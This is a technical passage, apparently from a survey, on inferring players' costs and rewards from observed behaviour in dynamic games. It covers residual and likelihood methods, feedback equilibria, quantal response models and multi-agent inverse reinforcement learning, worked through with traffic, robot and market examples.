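Some of the first work on several agents avoided these choices by giving the agents a common objective. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010) considered four traffic signals at separate intersections and a central controller that maximises a weighted sum of the signals' rewards. The controller is therefore a single agent whose action combines the four signals' actions. They adapted Ng and Russell's inequality to this controller, using the average reward per step instead of a discounted total.

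Each signal had four settings, and its state recorded whether the traffic waiting for each setting was low, medium or high, giving 81 possible states. The four signals together have about 43 million, so Natarajan and colleagues assumed equal, known weights and split the problem into a separate one for each signal. This is safe if the signals don't affect one another, but they can, because cars that leave one intersection drive on to the next.

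The number of waiting vehicles stayed roughly constant under the learned controller but grew rapidly under the demonstrators. Natarajan and colleagues took this as proof that they had found the correct rewards. However, the demonstrators were hand-written lists of rules with no underlying reward function, so the test showed that the inferred rewards were useful for controlling traffic, not that they were anyone's objectives. Peters and colleagues class the method as one limited to potential games. It would suit a city that controls all its traffic signals, but not drivers competing for space on the roads between those signals.

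Köpf and colleagues (2017) allowed each player its own objective but assumed that the analyst knows the feedback strategies of all players except one. Peters and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into inverse optimal control for a single agent. In Inga Charaja's example, suppose the analyst knows that player 2 always applies −x/3. Player 1 then faces the dynamics

dx/dt = −(4/3)x + u₁

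Obermayer and Muckler's formula for a single operator, K(K + 2a), gives the correct weight of 1 when K = 1/3 and a = 4/3. The analyst needs to know the other player's rule, not just its recorded actions, because treating those actions as a fixed plan gives the open-loop answer of 0.89.

Knowing the rule is realistic when the other player is a machine whose controller the analyst designed, such as a steering assistant that shares the wheel with a driver, but much less so when it is another driver. Mehr and colleagues criticise Inga and colleagues for a similar assumption, that the players' feedback policies are known in advance, and infer the cost functions without it.

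## How are players' costs computed from trajectories in a continuous game?

An analyst can compute every player's cost from a good recording without knowing any player's strategy in advance. The calculation is simplest when the players follow open-loop plans, because each player then solves an ordinary optimal control problem in which the others' plans are fixed.

### One linear problem per player

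Suppose the state changes according to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, u₁,ₜ, u₂,ₜ, …), and player i minimises the sum over time of a running cost gᵢ. For a state with a single component, player i's optimality conditions are

λᵢ,ₜ = ∂gᵢ/∂xₜ + (∂f/∂xₜ) λᵢ,ₜ₊₁

0 = ∂gᵢ/∂uᵢ,ₜ + (∂f/∂uᵢ,ₜ) λᵢ,ₜ₊₁

The multiplier λᵢ,ₜ is the rate at which player i's total cost would rise if the state at time t were slightly larger. The upper equation splits this rate into the effect on the cost at time t and the effect on later costs. The lower equation requires that no small change in the player's own action lowers that player's cost. Each player has separate multipliers because the same change in state may raise one player's cost more than another's. An open-loop Nash equilibrium satisfies the dynamics and both equations for every player.

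Let the two operators of the drifting machine now correct it twice instead of once. Operator i minimises

qᵢ(x₁² + x₂²) + uᵢ,₀² + uᵢ,₁²

The weights are again 1 and 2, and the starting error is 19. In the open-loop equilibrium, operator 1 applies −5 and then −1, and operator 2 applies −10 and then −2, so the error falls from 19 to 4 and then to 1.

To recover operator 1's weight, the analyst puts the recorded errors into the upper equation, which gives λ₂ = 2q and λ₁ = 8q + λ₂ = 10q. The lower equation gives −10 + λ₁ = 0 for the first correction and −2 + λ₂ = 0 for the second, and both imply q = 1. The same steps give q = 2 for operator 2.

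Operator 2's weight again does not appear in operator 1's equations, which are linear in the unknown weight and multipliers. Peters and colleagues explain that this holds in general if the recording of states and actions is perfect and each cost is a weighted sum of known features. The analyst then solves a separate linear problem for each player, even if the dynamics are nonlinear.

The equations rarely hold exactly for real recordings. In 2017, Rothfuß and colleagues, and separately Molloy and colleagues, therefore extended the residual method to games, choosing the weights that come closest to satisfying each player's equations. For continuous time, *Trustworthiness of Optimality Condition Violation in Inverse Dynamic Game Methods* (Karg, Kienzle and colleagues, 2024) writes this as a quadratic program for each player. The only unknowns are the player's cost weights and the starting values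 of the multipliers. As with one agent, the program is convex and therefore quick to solve.

Awasthi and Lamperski extended the residual method in 2020 to players with limits on their states or actions. Each limit adds a multiplier that is zero unless the player has reached that limit. In the earlier game with a single correction from x = 4, the operators applied −1 and −2 and left an error of 1. If operator 1's control cannot go below −1, the condition changes from q − 1 = 0 to q − 1 = μ, where μ is zero or positive. Any weight q of 1 or more now fits, because an operator who cared far more about the error would also have stopped at −1.

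### Estimating the costs and the true trajectory together

When the recording is noisy, splitting the problem by player can let errors in one player's data distort another player's weight. Suppose the analyst records the single-correction game twice and calculates the residuals from the recorded corrections. The sensor accurately reads operator 1's correction as −1 both times, but reads operator 2's as −1.5 the first time and −2.5 the second. Operator 1's equations then have residuals of 1.5q − 1 and 0.5q − 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest at q = 0.8, a fifth below operator 1's true weight. Operator 2's weight comes out at 1.4 instead of 2.

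The alternative is to find the weights whose equilibrium is closest to the recordings. Weights of 1 and 2 give equilibrium corrections of −1 and −2, which equal the averages of the recorded values, so this method recovers the true weights.

Peters and colleagues turn this idea into a single optimisation problem. Let y be the measurements, θ the weights of all players, and G the optimality conditions of all players together with the dynamics. The method searches over θ, the states x, the actions u and the multipliers λ to

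maximise p(y | x, u), subject to G(x, u, λ; θ) = 0

This method extends to games the one-agent approach of writing the optimality conditions into the problem as constraints. If the measurement noise is Gaussian, maximising the likelihood amounts to least squares. Unmeasured quantities, such as the players' speeds or actions, become extra unknowns, which the equilibrium conditions help to estimate. As in the one-agent version, the problem is not convex in general, so the answer can depend on where the solver starts. Peters and colleagues start it from a smoothed trajectory that obeys the dynamics but is computed without the equilibrium conditions.

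Peters and colleagues compared their method with the residual method on simulated traffic. Two vehicles had to reach fixed goals without colliding. The five weights in each vehicle's cost were for distance from the goal near the end, closeness to the other vehicle, speed, turning and acceleration. They generated 40 noisy recordings at each of 22 noise levels, 880 in all, each covering a single 25-second interaction. They ran both methods once with the full state and once without the vehicles' speeds. Since the residual method needs complete data, they first estimated the missing states and actions for it, again using the dynamics but not the game.

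Without noise, both methods recovered the true weights. As noise increased, the residual method's estimates deteriorated much faster than the joint method's. In 104 of the 880 cases with full observation and 218 of those with partial observation, the residual method's weights gave a game too badly conditioned for Peters and colleagues to compute an equilibrium. This can happen, for example, when the estimated cost of being close to the other vehicle dominates the cost of effort. The joint method had no such failures. Both methods were given the correct features and kind of equilibrium, so the test did not measure how wrong assumptions about either would affect the estimates.

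The joint method was also more accurate with five vehicles on a highway, where each driver had a preferred lane and speed. Hiding the speeds barely changed the accuracy of the residual method's weights but made its predicted trajectories considerably worse. Some weights affect the trajectory much more than others. The joint method accounts for this because it compares trajectories, whereas the residual method only minimizes the error in the equations.

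### When the recording stops early

A car that has to predict its neighbours' behaviour must infer their objectives before the interaction is over. Suppose an analyst sees only the operators' first corrections, −5 and −10, which bring the error from 19 to 4. If the analyst treats this as the whole game, the conditions are 4q₁ = 5 and 4q₂ = 10, which give weights of 1.25 and 2.5. Both are a quarter too high because the operators were also trying to reduce an error that the analyst has not seen yet.

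An analyst who knows that a second round is coming can treat x₂ as an unknown. Operator 1's condition becomes q₁(4 + x₂) = 5 and operator 2's becomes q₂(4 + x₂) = 10. The second round's conditions require x₂ = 4/(1 + q₁ + q₂). The solution is q₁ = 1, q₂ = 2 and x₂ = 1, which gives the correct weights and predicts the second round.

Peters and colleagues found the same effect in their two-vehicle game. They gave each method observations from between 5 and 15 of the 25 time steps and used it to predict the next 10. The joint method predicted better from 5 steps than the residual method did from 15. In one case, a vehicle turned left early to avoid a later encounter. The joint method inferred a modest dislike of closeness from the turn, because it modelled the encounter still to come. The residual method assumed the game ended at the last observation, when the vehicles were still far apart.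 It could fit the turn only by inferring an extreme dislike of closeness, so it predicted that the vehicles would rush away from each other.

The residual method was faster, but the joint method's running time was still moderate. For continuous use, Peters and colleagues limit the size of the problem by keeping only the last few seconds of data. In the five-vehicle highway simulation, they used the last 5 seconds of data to predict the next 10 seconds.

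### Do people play the assumed game?

Researchers have used these methods to study how two people steer together and how two birds avoid a collision. In such cases nobody knows in advance which features belong in the cost or whether the behaviour is an equilibrium. Karg and colleagues show that a small residual can't settle these questions.

Karg and colleagues call the residual trustworthy if the weights that minimize it also give the predicted trajectory closest to the recorded one. This fails if the cost lacks a feature that matters. In their example, a single agent controls an object's acceleration and wants to keep the object's position and speed and its own effort close to zero. When they left position out of the assumed cost, the speed weight that minimized the residual was clearly different from the one that gave the closest trajectory, and the predicted movements did not even follow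 similar trends. With all the features included, the two choices nearly agreed, even after they added noise to the recording.

A tiny residual can also accompany a very poor prediction. In a simulated game between two mobile robots, the residual method reached a residual of about 10⁻⁷, but the trajectory error was about 2,800, even though a nearly perfect fit was possible. The trajectory error adds up the deviations in positions and controls, each relative to its largest recorded size. It was high because Karg and colleagues had rewritten the cost of missing the target in a way that let a trajectory satisfy the optimality conditions without being optimal. When they required large weights on reaching the targets, the trajectory error fell to about 13.

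Karg and colleagues then tested the model on people. In each of four pairs, two participants used game controllers to drive simulated robots to separate targets within five seconds, without talking to each other or letting the robots collide. Each pair practised together for 10 trials and then completed 10 recorded trials. Of the 40 recorded trials, 26 were valid. The assumed costs depended on effort, distance from the target and closeness to the other robot. Karg and colleagues estimated the weights of these terms with the residual method and with a bilevel search that compared whole trajectories.

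In 19 of the 26 trials, they could not compute an equilibrium from the residual method's weights. In the trial that the model fitted best, the trajectory error was 353 with these weights and 250 with those from the bilevel search. However, the bilevel search took over an hour per trial on average, while the residual method took about half a second.

Even the bilevel search left errors between 250 and 777, far above the 13 for trajectories that the model had generated. Karg and colleagues therefore rejected the model as a description of how the participants controlled their robots. In the model, each player makes one smooth movement to the target, but the participants' speeds rose and fell several times, which suggests that they headed for intermediate points and chose new ones as they watched each other. One participant drove around the other robot completely. The model also left out reaction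 times.

The predicted positions were still close to the real ones in most trials, so the model may be good enough for a robot that only needs to avoid people. Karg and colleagues recommend first using the slow search to find a cost that fits, then using the residual method where speed matters, for example to adapt the weights to a new person.

### Players who respond to each other

People who keep watching each other are playing something closer to a feedback game, which is harder to invert. Suppose the two operators see the error left after their first corrections and choose their second corrections in response. With the same weights and starting error, operator 1 now applies −4.75 and then −1.06, and operator 2 applies −10.03 and then −2.11. The error falls from 19 to 4.22 and then to 1.06.

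The open-loop equations give conflicting values of q on this record. Operator 1's second correction implies q = 1, but the first implies q(4.22 + 1.06) = 4.75, so q = 0.9. Operator 1 corrects slightly less in the first round because operator 2's second correction will be half the error it sees. An extra unit of error after the first round therefore adds only half a unit to the error that operator 1 faces in the second. Including this response changes the condition to q(4.22 + 0.53) = 4.75, which again gives q = 1.

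One recording shows how operator 2 responded to an error of 4.22, but not how it would have responded to a different error. The analyst has to either estimate operator 2's rule from more varied recordings or compute it by solving the game. Li and colleagues, whose pursuit game showed how badly the open-loop assumption can mislead, took the second approach in 2023. They extended the likelihood method of Peters and colleagues to feedback equilibria, using approximate gradients of the game's solution to improve the cost estimates step by step.

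Estimating the rules directly works well in linear-quadratic games without a deadline, where each player's action is a constant multiple of the state. Martirosyan and Cao (2023), in *Inverse linear-quadratic nonzero-sum differential games*, do this in four steps:

1. Estimate every player's feedback rule by regressing the recorded actions on the states.
2. Guess a set of costs and solve the resulting game.
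3. Adjust the matrices that give each player's total cost from each starting state until they imply the estimated rules.
4. Put these matrices into the players' Riccati equations to obtain the costs.

*Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Linear-quadratic Dynamic Non-cooperative Games* (2023), by the same researchers, treats discrete time and handles each player separately. With the other players' rules fixed, each player's problem is the single-agent one that Köpf and colleagues solved, but the analyst doesn't need to know those rules in advance if the recordings are good enough to estimate them. Both papers also describe versions for unknown dynamics. *Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Non-Cooperative Linear-Quadratic Output-feedback Differential Games* (Martirosyan and Cao, 2024) extends the approach to players who each see only part of the state, so the inferred costs must lead to rules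 that use only what each player can see.

### Many costs for the same behaviour

These algorithms return one of many possible sets of costs. Martirosyan and Cao call two games equivalent if they have the same dynamics and the same equilibrium feedback rules, and show how to generate infinitely many equivalent games from a single solution. Inga and colleagues studied such solution sets for linear-quadratic games in a separate 2019 paper.

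Games have a source of ambiguity that a single agent's problem lacks, because a player may care about the other players' effort. In Inga Charaja's example, two players control an error with dx/dt = −x + u₁ + u₂, and each applies −x/3 in the feedback equilibrium. Let player 1 minimise the integral of

qx² + u₁² + ru₂²

Since u₂ = −x/3, the last term equals rx²/9, and the behaviour shows only that q + r/9 = 1. Player 1 might dislike error and be indifferent to player 2's effort (q = 1, r = 0), or it might be indifferent to error and want only to spare player 2 effort (q = 0, r = 9). Both explanations produce the same rules, so no recording of this equilibrium can distinguish them.

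The two explanations of player 1's behavior lead to different predictions if player 2 leaves. If player 1 dislikes error, it would then apply about −0.41x to correct the error alone, whereas if it only wanted to spare player 2 effort, it would do nothing. Many models rule out concern for others' effort, which leaves a single answer, but one determined by that assumption rather than by the data.

### From one estimate to a distribution

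A short recording may not be enough to determine the assumed cost, even when it has only one unknown. Filtering methods therefore keep a range of estimates and revise it with each new observation. Le Cleac'h and colleagues (2021) used an unscented Kalman filter, which represents the range by an average, a measure of spread and a few well-chosen test values.

Suppose operator 2's weight is known to be 2, and the filter estimates operator 1's weight as 1 ± 0.5. For the single correction from x = 4, the analyst solves the game with test values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for operator 1's weight, which gives predicted corrections by operator 1 of −0.57, −1 and −1.33, respectively. If operator 1 applies −1.2, the filter raises its estimate above 1 and narrows the range. The change is larger if the sensor is accurate.

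This requires solving several games for every update. It also assumes that the plausible values cluster around a single peak, which doesn't suit a driver who will either go straight or turn left. A particle filter, which tracks many candidate values, can represent both possibilities but requires solving many more games. When Peters tried one in 2020, he estimated only one parameter.

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, move most of this computation into training. Their model is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data into a few random variables and reconstruct the data from them. The first network turns recent observations of another driver into a distribution over these variables. The second turns each sample from that distribution into a candidate objective, such as a goal position.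 A game solver then computes the equilibrium trajectory for that objective, and training adjusts both networks to make the computed trajectories match the recorded ones. The networks can therefore learn the objectives without anyone labelling what the drivers wanted.

Training requires knowing how the equilibrium changes when the objective changes. If F(v, θ) = 0 stands for the equilibrium conditions that hold with equality, and v for the solution and its multipliers, then

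∂F/∂θ + (∂F/∂v)(∂v/∂θ) = 0

and solving this linear equation gives ∂v/∂θ without solving the game again. For the two operators, the leftover error e satisfies e(1 + q₁ + q₂) = 4. Differentiating with respect to q₁ gives e + (1 + q₁ + q₂) ∂e/∂q₁ = 0. With e = 1 and weights of 1 and 2, a small increase in q₁ therefore lowers the error at a rate of 1/4.

After training, sampling a possible objective no longer requires the game solver. In the experiments, the program drew 1,000 samples in about 7 milliseconds.

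Jain and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated encounters at an intersection, where an oncoming car was equally likely to go straight or turn left. They counted a collision whenever the robot car came closer to the other car than it ever did when it knew the other driver's goal. The table shows how often this happened in the most dangerous encounters, those in which the other car turned left and reached the intersection first.

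| What the robot car planned for | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| The whole inferred distribution of goals | 0.0% |
| Only the most probable goal in that distribution | 0.78% |
| The single goal that best fitted the observed motion | 17.05% |
| A goal drawn from the learned prior, ignoring the observed motion | 17.83% |

Estimating only the best-fitting goal was hardly better than ignoring the other car's motion. Before the car began to turn, many goals fitted its motion about equally well, so the estimate was close to arbitrary. The robot often assumed that the other car would go straight and committed to crossing. When it used the full distribution over goals, it also considered that the car might turn, and gave way. This caution slightly slowed the robot in some encounters where the other car did go straight.

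A second simulation shows that the method stays uncertain when the behaviour is uninformative. Two cars drive in a single lane, and most rear drivers want to travel at about 6 or 14 metres per second. If the car in front travels at only 5, both kinds of driver follow at about 5. In such cases the inferred distribution of the rear driver's desired speed stayed broad, with two peaks. When the car in front was faster than the rear driver wanted to go, the distribution narrowed to the correct speed.

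Images can help before there is any motion to observe. In a photorealistic version of the intersection, Jain and colleagues made the left-turning cars blue and the others red, to stand in for turn signals. In the most dangerous encounters, the collision rate was 1.57% when the method used trajectories alone and 0.0% when it also used an image. However, a colour that always reveals the driver's intention is much more informative than most real cues. The other cars in all these experiments behaved like those in the training data, so the results do not show how well the learned distributions would suit real drivers.

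### Constraints, and transfer to other surfaces

When players must obey a shared constraint, such as keeping a minimum distance, the analyst needs to separate what they want from what the constraint forces them to do. A car may turn sharply because its planned route bends there or because it would otherwise come too close to another car. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2026) addresses this problem for games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The relevant equilibrium is a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no player can lower its cost by changing only its own strategy while still obeying the constraint.

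Ren and Kamgarpour assume that the analyst knows the constraint, the dynamics and the players' feedback rules. A linear constraint on the average trajectory affects the players like an extra linear term in their costs. Ren and Kamgarpour therefore first ignore the constraint and find the quadratic weights and the total linear term of each cost. They then work out how much of the linear term comes from the constraint, using the condition that a constraint has no influence when the average trajectory is strictly within its limit. The rest of the linear term reflects the player's own preference, such as the route a driver wants to follow.

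Ren and Kamgarpour tried this on 100 random simulated games in which three players wanted to be near the same point but had to stay at least 0.5 apart on average. The inferred costs and constraint effects closely reproduced the original rules and trajectories. They did not prove that the second step always has a solution, or that the solution is unique, but it had a solution in every game they tried.

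For games without constraints, Ren and Kamgarpour also bounded how much each player's true cost changes when someone uses the inferred costs on a different system. They proved that, for small errors, the change is at most proportional to the errors in the dynamics and the inferred weights. The constant of proportionality grows extremely fast with the length of the game, so the bound gives little indication of how large the change will be in practice. In a simulation of three cars crossing an intersection, the change was roughly proportional to the errors up to a size of 0.075 and grew faster for larger errors.

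They then ran three small wheeled robots, each with its own destination, on four surfaces. They computed an equilibrium for the lab floor from known costs and inferred new costs from it. For each surface, they measured how the wheels responded and calculated a new equilibrium from the inferred costs. The table shows how much the robots' total cost differed from what the original costs would have produced, averaged over 10 runs.

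| Surface | Difference in total cost | Change in dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Lab floor | 0.77 | none |
| Paper | 2.46 | 0.195 |
| Fabric | 6.13 | 0.618 |
| Wet floor | 42.25 | 2.81 |

On paper and fabric, the difference grew in proportion to the change in dynamics, by about 8.7 per unit above the lab-floor value, and the robots roughly followed the intended paths. On the wet floor, the robots' wheels slipped and the robots did not move. Better cost estimates would probably not have helped there, because the robots lacked the grip to carry out any plan.

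## How are players' rewards estimated when their choices are noisy?

The same driver at the same ramp sometimes goes ahead and sometimes gives way. Most methods for continuous games do not model this inconsistency. They assume that players choose exact equilibrium actions and that any scatter in the data is sensor noise. For a single agent, the maximum-entropy model uses the inconsistency to measure how strong a preference is. This is harder with several players, because the value of each player's action depends on the other players' choices, which are also noisy.

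### Noisy players in equilibrium

The game theorists McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the quantal response equilibrium in 1995. Every player in it chooses better actions more often, and "better" takes the other players' noise into account. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it for Markov games, where player i's policy is

πᵢ(a | s) = exp(λQᵢ(s, a)) / Σ exp(λQᵢ(s, a′))

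Here Qᵢ(s, a) is player i's expected total reward after taking action a in state s, averaged over the other players' actions under their policies. The parameter λ measures the precision of the players' choices, which are random at λ = 0 and approach a Nash equilibrium as λ grows. The formula is the maximum-entropy choice rule when there is only one player. With several players, each Qᵢ depends on the other players' policies, which in turn depend on player i's, so the equilibrium is a set of policies that are all noisy responses to one another.

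In the earlier example of two drivers at a ramp, noise changes the drivers' average behaviour as well as scattering it. Each driver's penalty is 10 if both go and 3 if both give way. If only one goes, that driver's penalty is 0 and the other's is 1. If driver B goes with probability p, driver A's average penalty is 10p for going and 3 − 2p for giving way. With λ = 1, A's odds of going are therefore exp(3 − 12p). If the two drivers behave alike, A's probability of going must also be p, which gives p ≈ 0.315. The probability is about 0.39 for noisier drivers (λ = 1/4) and 0.25 in the Nash equilibrium where both behave alike.

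At λ = 1 the drivers have two other equilibria, in which one driver goes 95% of the time and the other almost never goes. A quantal response equilibrium is not unique in every game, but *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains that it is unique in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

An observer can estimate a penalty without finding these equilibria. Suppose the observer knows every penalty except c, the penalty for both going, and sees that each driver goes 31.5% of the time. A's log-odds of going are ln(0.315/0.685) = −0.78. Under the model they equal 3 − 2p − cp, and substituting p = 0.315 gives c ≈ 10. This estimate depends on the assumed noise, and with λ = 2 it would be 8.8. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* therefore estimates the payoffs and the noise level together, for zero-sum games.

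An observer who ignored driver B would conclude that A slightly dislikes going, by 0.78, and would predict that A goes 31.5% of the time even on an empty road. A would actually go 95% of the time on an empty road.

### The economists' two steps

Economists have long used this shortcut to study competing firms. Suppose pairs of identical shops share shrinking local markets. Each month, the owners decide at the same time whether to stay open or close for good. Closing is worth 0, λ is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. In records from many towns, a shop with a competitor closes in 40% of months and a shop on its own in 10%. The analyst wants to estimate a shop's monthly profit in each situation.

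The first step is to estimate every player's choice probabilities, which here are the two closing rates. The second is to hold the competitor's probabilities fixed and solve for one shop's payoffs. Closing is worth 0, so its probability is exp(0 − V), where V is the value of being in that situation. Hence V = −ln P(close), which is 2.303 for a shop on its own and 0.916 for a shop with a competitor. Recovering values from choice probabilities in this way is Hotz and Miller's idea. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives a single-agent version that can use any action as the reference.

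The value of staying open equals the log-odds of staying, 2.197 and 0.405. It also equals this month's profit r plus the discounted value of next month:

2.197 = r(alone) + 0.9 × 2.303

0.405 = r(competitor) + 0.9 × (0.4 × 2.303 + 0.6 × 0.916)

The second equation includes the 40% chance that the competitor closes. The solution is a profit of 0.12 for a shop alone and a loss of 0.92 for a shop with a competitor. Owners accept this loss partly because the competitor may close first. An analyst who treated the competitor as permanent would infer a loss of only 0.42. If the city then paid the competitor to stay open, that analyst would still expect the shop to close in 40% of months instead of the correct 62%.

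Most games have no action that ends a player's involvement, so the analyst has to simulate future play from the estimated policies. Bajari, Benkard and Levin (2007), in *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition*, simulate what a firm would earn under its estimated policy and under slightly different ones, holding its competitors' policies fixed, and look for payoffs that make the estimated policy the most profitable. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, choose the payoffs that make the observed choices most likely given the estimated policies. They can then use these payoffs to compute improved policies and repeat the process.

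Neither method has to solve the game for each candidate set of payoffs, but both depend heavily on the first step. If the records covered only 20 months of shops on their own, one closure instead of two would change the closing rate from 10% to 5% and the estimated loss from 0.92 to 1.17. Repeating the steps can reduce such errors, but Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler showed in 2010 that it can lead to the wrong payoffs if the equilibrium is unstable. The symmetric equilibrium at the ramp, where each driver goes 31.5% of the time, is unstable. If each driver expected the other to go 32% of the time, both would go 30.2% of the time. If each then expected 30.2%, both would go 35.0% of the time, which is even further from the equilibrium.

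The data must also come from a single equilibrium. If an analyst combines records from two ramps, one where A nearly always goes and one where B does, each driver appears to go 47.6% of the time. The calculation that gave a collision penalty of 10 then gives 4.5.

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning often makes the same reduction. In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) turn a problem with N players into N single-agent problems, each of which treats the other players' behaviour as part of the environment. They warn that rewards learned this way without further structure can produce bad behaviour when the other players change. For example, a learned reward that makes giving way worth 0.78 more than going fits driver A's record but fails on the empty road. Fu and colleagues also looked for conditions that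 determine the rewards precisely. In auctions and some other games, they learned rewards that generalised to new settings.

The two fields differ more in their goals than in this step. Economists usually want to estimate a few interpretable payoffs to predict the effect of a merger or subsidy, so they report how uncertain each estimate is. Machine-learning researchers often want a policy for many states and accept a neural network as the reward. The economists' second step usually also requires estimates of the transition probabilities, as *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) points out, and these are hard to obtain when the state is complex.

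### Learning rewards with one classifier per player

Yu and colleagues wanted a method for large Markov games with unknown dynamics. A quantal response equilibrium was inconvenient because it gives no direct formula for the probability of a joint action, so they replaced it with a new concept, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium.

Suppose driver A sees B's current choice and redraws its own, with better actions exponentially more likely. B then redraws in response to A's new choice, and they keep taking turns. In the long run, each pair of choices comes up a fixed share of the time, and these shares are the equilibrium. The table compares this equilibrium with the quantal response equilibrium in which both drivers behave alike, again at λ = 1.

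| Outcome at the ramp | Quantal response equilibrium | Stochastic best response equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| One goes, the other gives way | 43% | 97.6% |
| Both give way | 47% | 2.4% |
| Both go | 10% | 0.006% |

The new concept suits drivers who can read each other's intentions, because each responds to the other's actual choice. Drivers who decide independently know only how often the other tends to go, so A goes equally often whether or not B does. An analyst who assumed the new concept would wrongly infer from their records that A doesn't care what B does.

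For a game with many steps, Yu and colleagues apply the same procedure backwards from the last step and include the value of later play in each choice. To fit the rewards, they use the pseudolikelihood, which multiplies each player's probability of its own action given everyone else's actual actions:

Σ log P(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ, s)

where the sum runs over players and observations and a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions. With five players and ten actions each, the full likelihood would have to account for 100,000 joint actions in every state. The pseudolikelihood compares only ten alternatives for each player.

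As in single-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a classifier then replaces the calculations that would require known dynamics. Each player i has its own:

Dᵢ = exp fᵢ / (exp fᵢ + πᵢ(aᵢ | s))

fᵢ = gᵢ(s, a) + γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s)

Here a contains everyone's actions, but πᵢ is player i's learned policy alone. The function gᵢ estimates the reward. The terms with hᵢ can account for differences in the value of states, and they cancel along a trajectory except at its two ends, so they do not affect which behaviour is best. In each round, the learned policies play the game, the classifiers learn to distinguish the policies' play from the experts', and training adjusts each policy to increase the reward fᵢ − log πᵢ.

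In simulated tasks that mixed cooperation and competition, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true ones. The learned policies also imitated the experts significantly better than those from a multi-agent version of Ho and Ermon's method. But skilled players rarely collide, so a learned reward could correlate well with the true one in their data and still be wrong about collisions. The approach improved on earlier methods that needed a table of all states, but later researchers still found it hard to infer rewards with several agents. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, note that extra agents make the environment less stable and the estimates more variable, which widens the gap between learned and true objectives.

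### Noise around a continuous equilibrium

Mehr and colleagues kept the assumption that players act independently and extended the quantal response equilibrium to continuous states and actions. In their entropic cost equilibrium, every player i chooses an action at each step with probability density proportional to exp(−Q̄ᵢ(s, a)), where Q̄ᵢ is player i's expected total cost, averaged over the other players' noisy actions.

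They prove that these policies are exactly the feedback Nash equilibria of a modified game, in which the entropy of each player's policy is subtracted from its cost. Each player thus behaves as if it valued randomness, and it solves an ordinary maximum-entropy problem when the others' policies are fixed. To support the assumption that choices are noisy, they cite laboratory experiments in which the quantal response equilibrium described people's choices well where Nash predictions were far off.

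With linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the players' Riccati equations give the solution directly. Each policy is a normal distribution whose mean is the action in the ordinary feedback Nash equilibrium. Its variance is smaller when deviations add more to the player's cost. For the two operators who correct an error of 4 with weights of 1 and 2, the mean corrections are −1 and −2, and the variances are 1/(2(1 + qᵢ)), or 0.25 and 0.17. Four times as much noise would quadruple the variances but leave the means unchanged, unlike in the ramp example. As with a single operator, the scatter in the actions also shows the scale of the costs.

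For nonlinear games, Mehr and colleagues start from a guessed trajectory and approximate the game around it by a linear-quadratic one. They solve this approximation, move the trajectory a small step towards the solution and repeat. To infer the costs, they write each as a weighted sum of known features and match the features of the demonstrations:

1. Choose starting weights for all players.
2. Sample equilibrium trajectories under the current weights and average player 1's features over them.
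3. Raise player 1's weight on any feature that is less common in the demonstrations than in the samples, and lower it on any that is more common.
4. Sample new trajectories, because player 1's new weights change everyone's behaviour, and update the next player.
5. Continue through the players until the features match.

With one player, this update follows the gradient of the likelihood. With several, the other players' policies change too, so the update no longer follows that gradient and the single-agent argument for convergence doesn't apply. In the experiments, the weights converged to the same values from different starting points and with the players in different orders.

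They criticize Inga and colleagues' 2019 method for leaving out this interdependence, since it gives each player a separate probability distribution over whole trajectories and so calculates one player's weights without the others'. For feedback games, the method first needs every player's policy. Mehr and colleagues object that it takes these policies as known, which is a little unfair because Inga and colleagues also allow the analyst to estimate them from the recordings. When the policies are estimated, the method is a continuous counterpart of the economists' two steps and has the same weakness. In a simulated linear-quadratic game with feedback players, the largest error in the reproduced states was 1.3% of the state's peak value with clean recordings but 36% with the noisiest ones. For open-loop players, whose policies the method doesn't need, the errors were 1.2% and 5.5%.

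### Tests on simulated agents and real drivers

Mehr and colleagues first simulated two or three agents that had to reach their goals without colliding. From 200 demonstrations, they inferred how much weight each agent put on following a straight path, keeping away from others and saving effort. They compared this with Levine and Koltun's single-agent method, which treated the other agents as obstacles. They then simulated play from new starting positions under the inferred costs and measured how far each feature's distribution was from the true one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.

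In one two-agent test, agent 1's divergence on closeness to the other agent was 0.044 with the game-based method and 1.766 with the single-agent method. On path-following, it was 0.054 and 1.701. The game-based method did better in 27 of 30 comparisons, and the three exceptions were all on effort in one of the three-agent tests. The demonstrations came from the same equilibrium model that the game-based method assumes, so the results show how much ignoring the interaction can matter, but not whether people play this way. The game-based method was slow, taking about 2 hours for two agents and 26 hours for three.

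Mehr and colleagues tested the method on human driving, using 87 recordings of cars merging at one highway ramp in China from the public INTERACTION dataset. They modelled the merging car and the car behind it as players, and the car in front as an obstacle. They inferred weights for nine features of efficiency, comfort and safety. For comparison, they fitted the intelligent driver model, a hand-designed car-following model, to the same data.

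As already noted, the game-based method predicted the drivers' behaviour better than the single-agent method. The averages over simulated merges are less one-sided:

| | Recorded | Game-based | Single-agent | Driver model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging car's speed (m/s) | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.95 | 2.88 |
| Following car's speed (m/s) | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 2.57 |
| Merging car's distance to car in front (m) | 7.77 | 7.44 | 8.04 | 7.95 |
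| Merging car's distance to car behind (m) | 7.45 | 8.72 | 7.01 | 6.84 |

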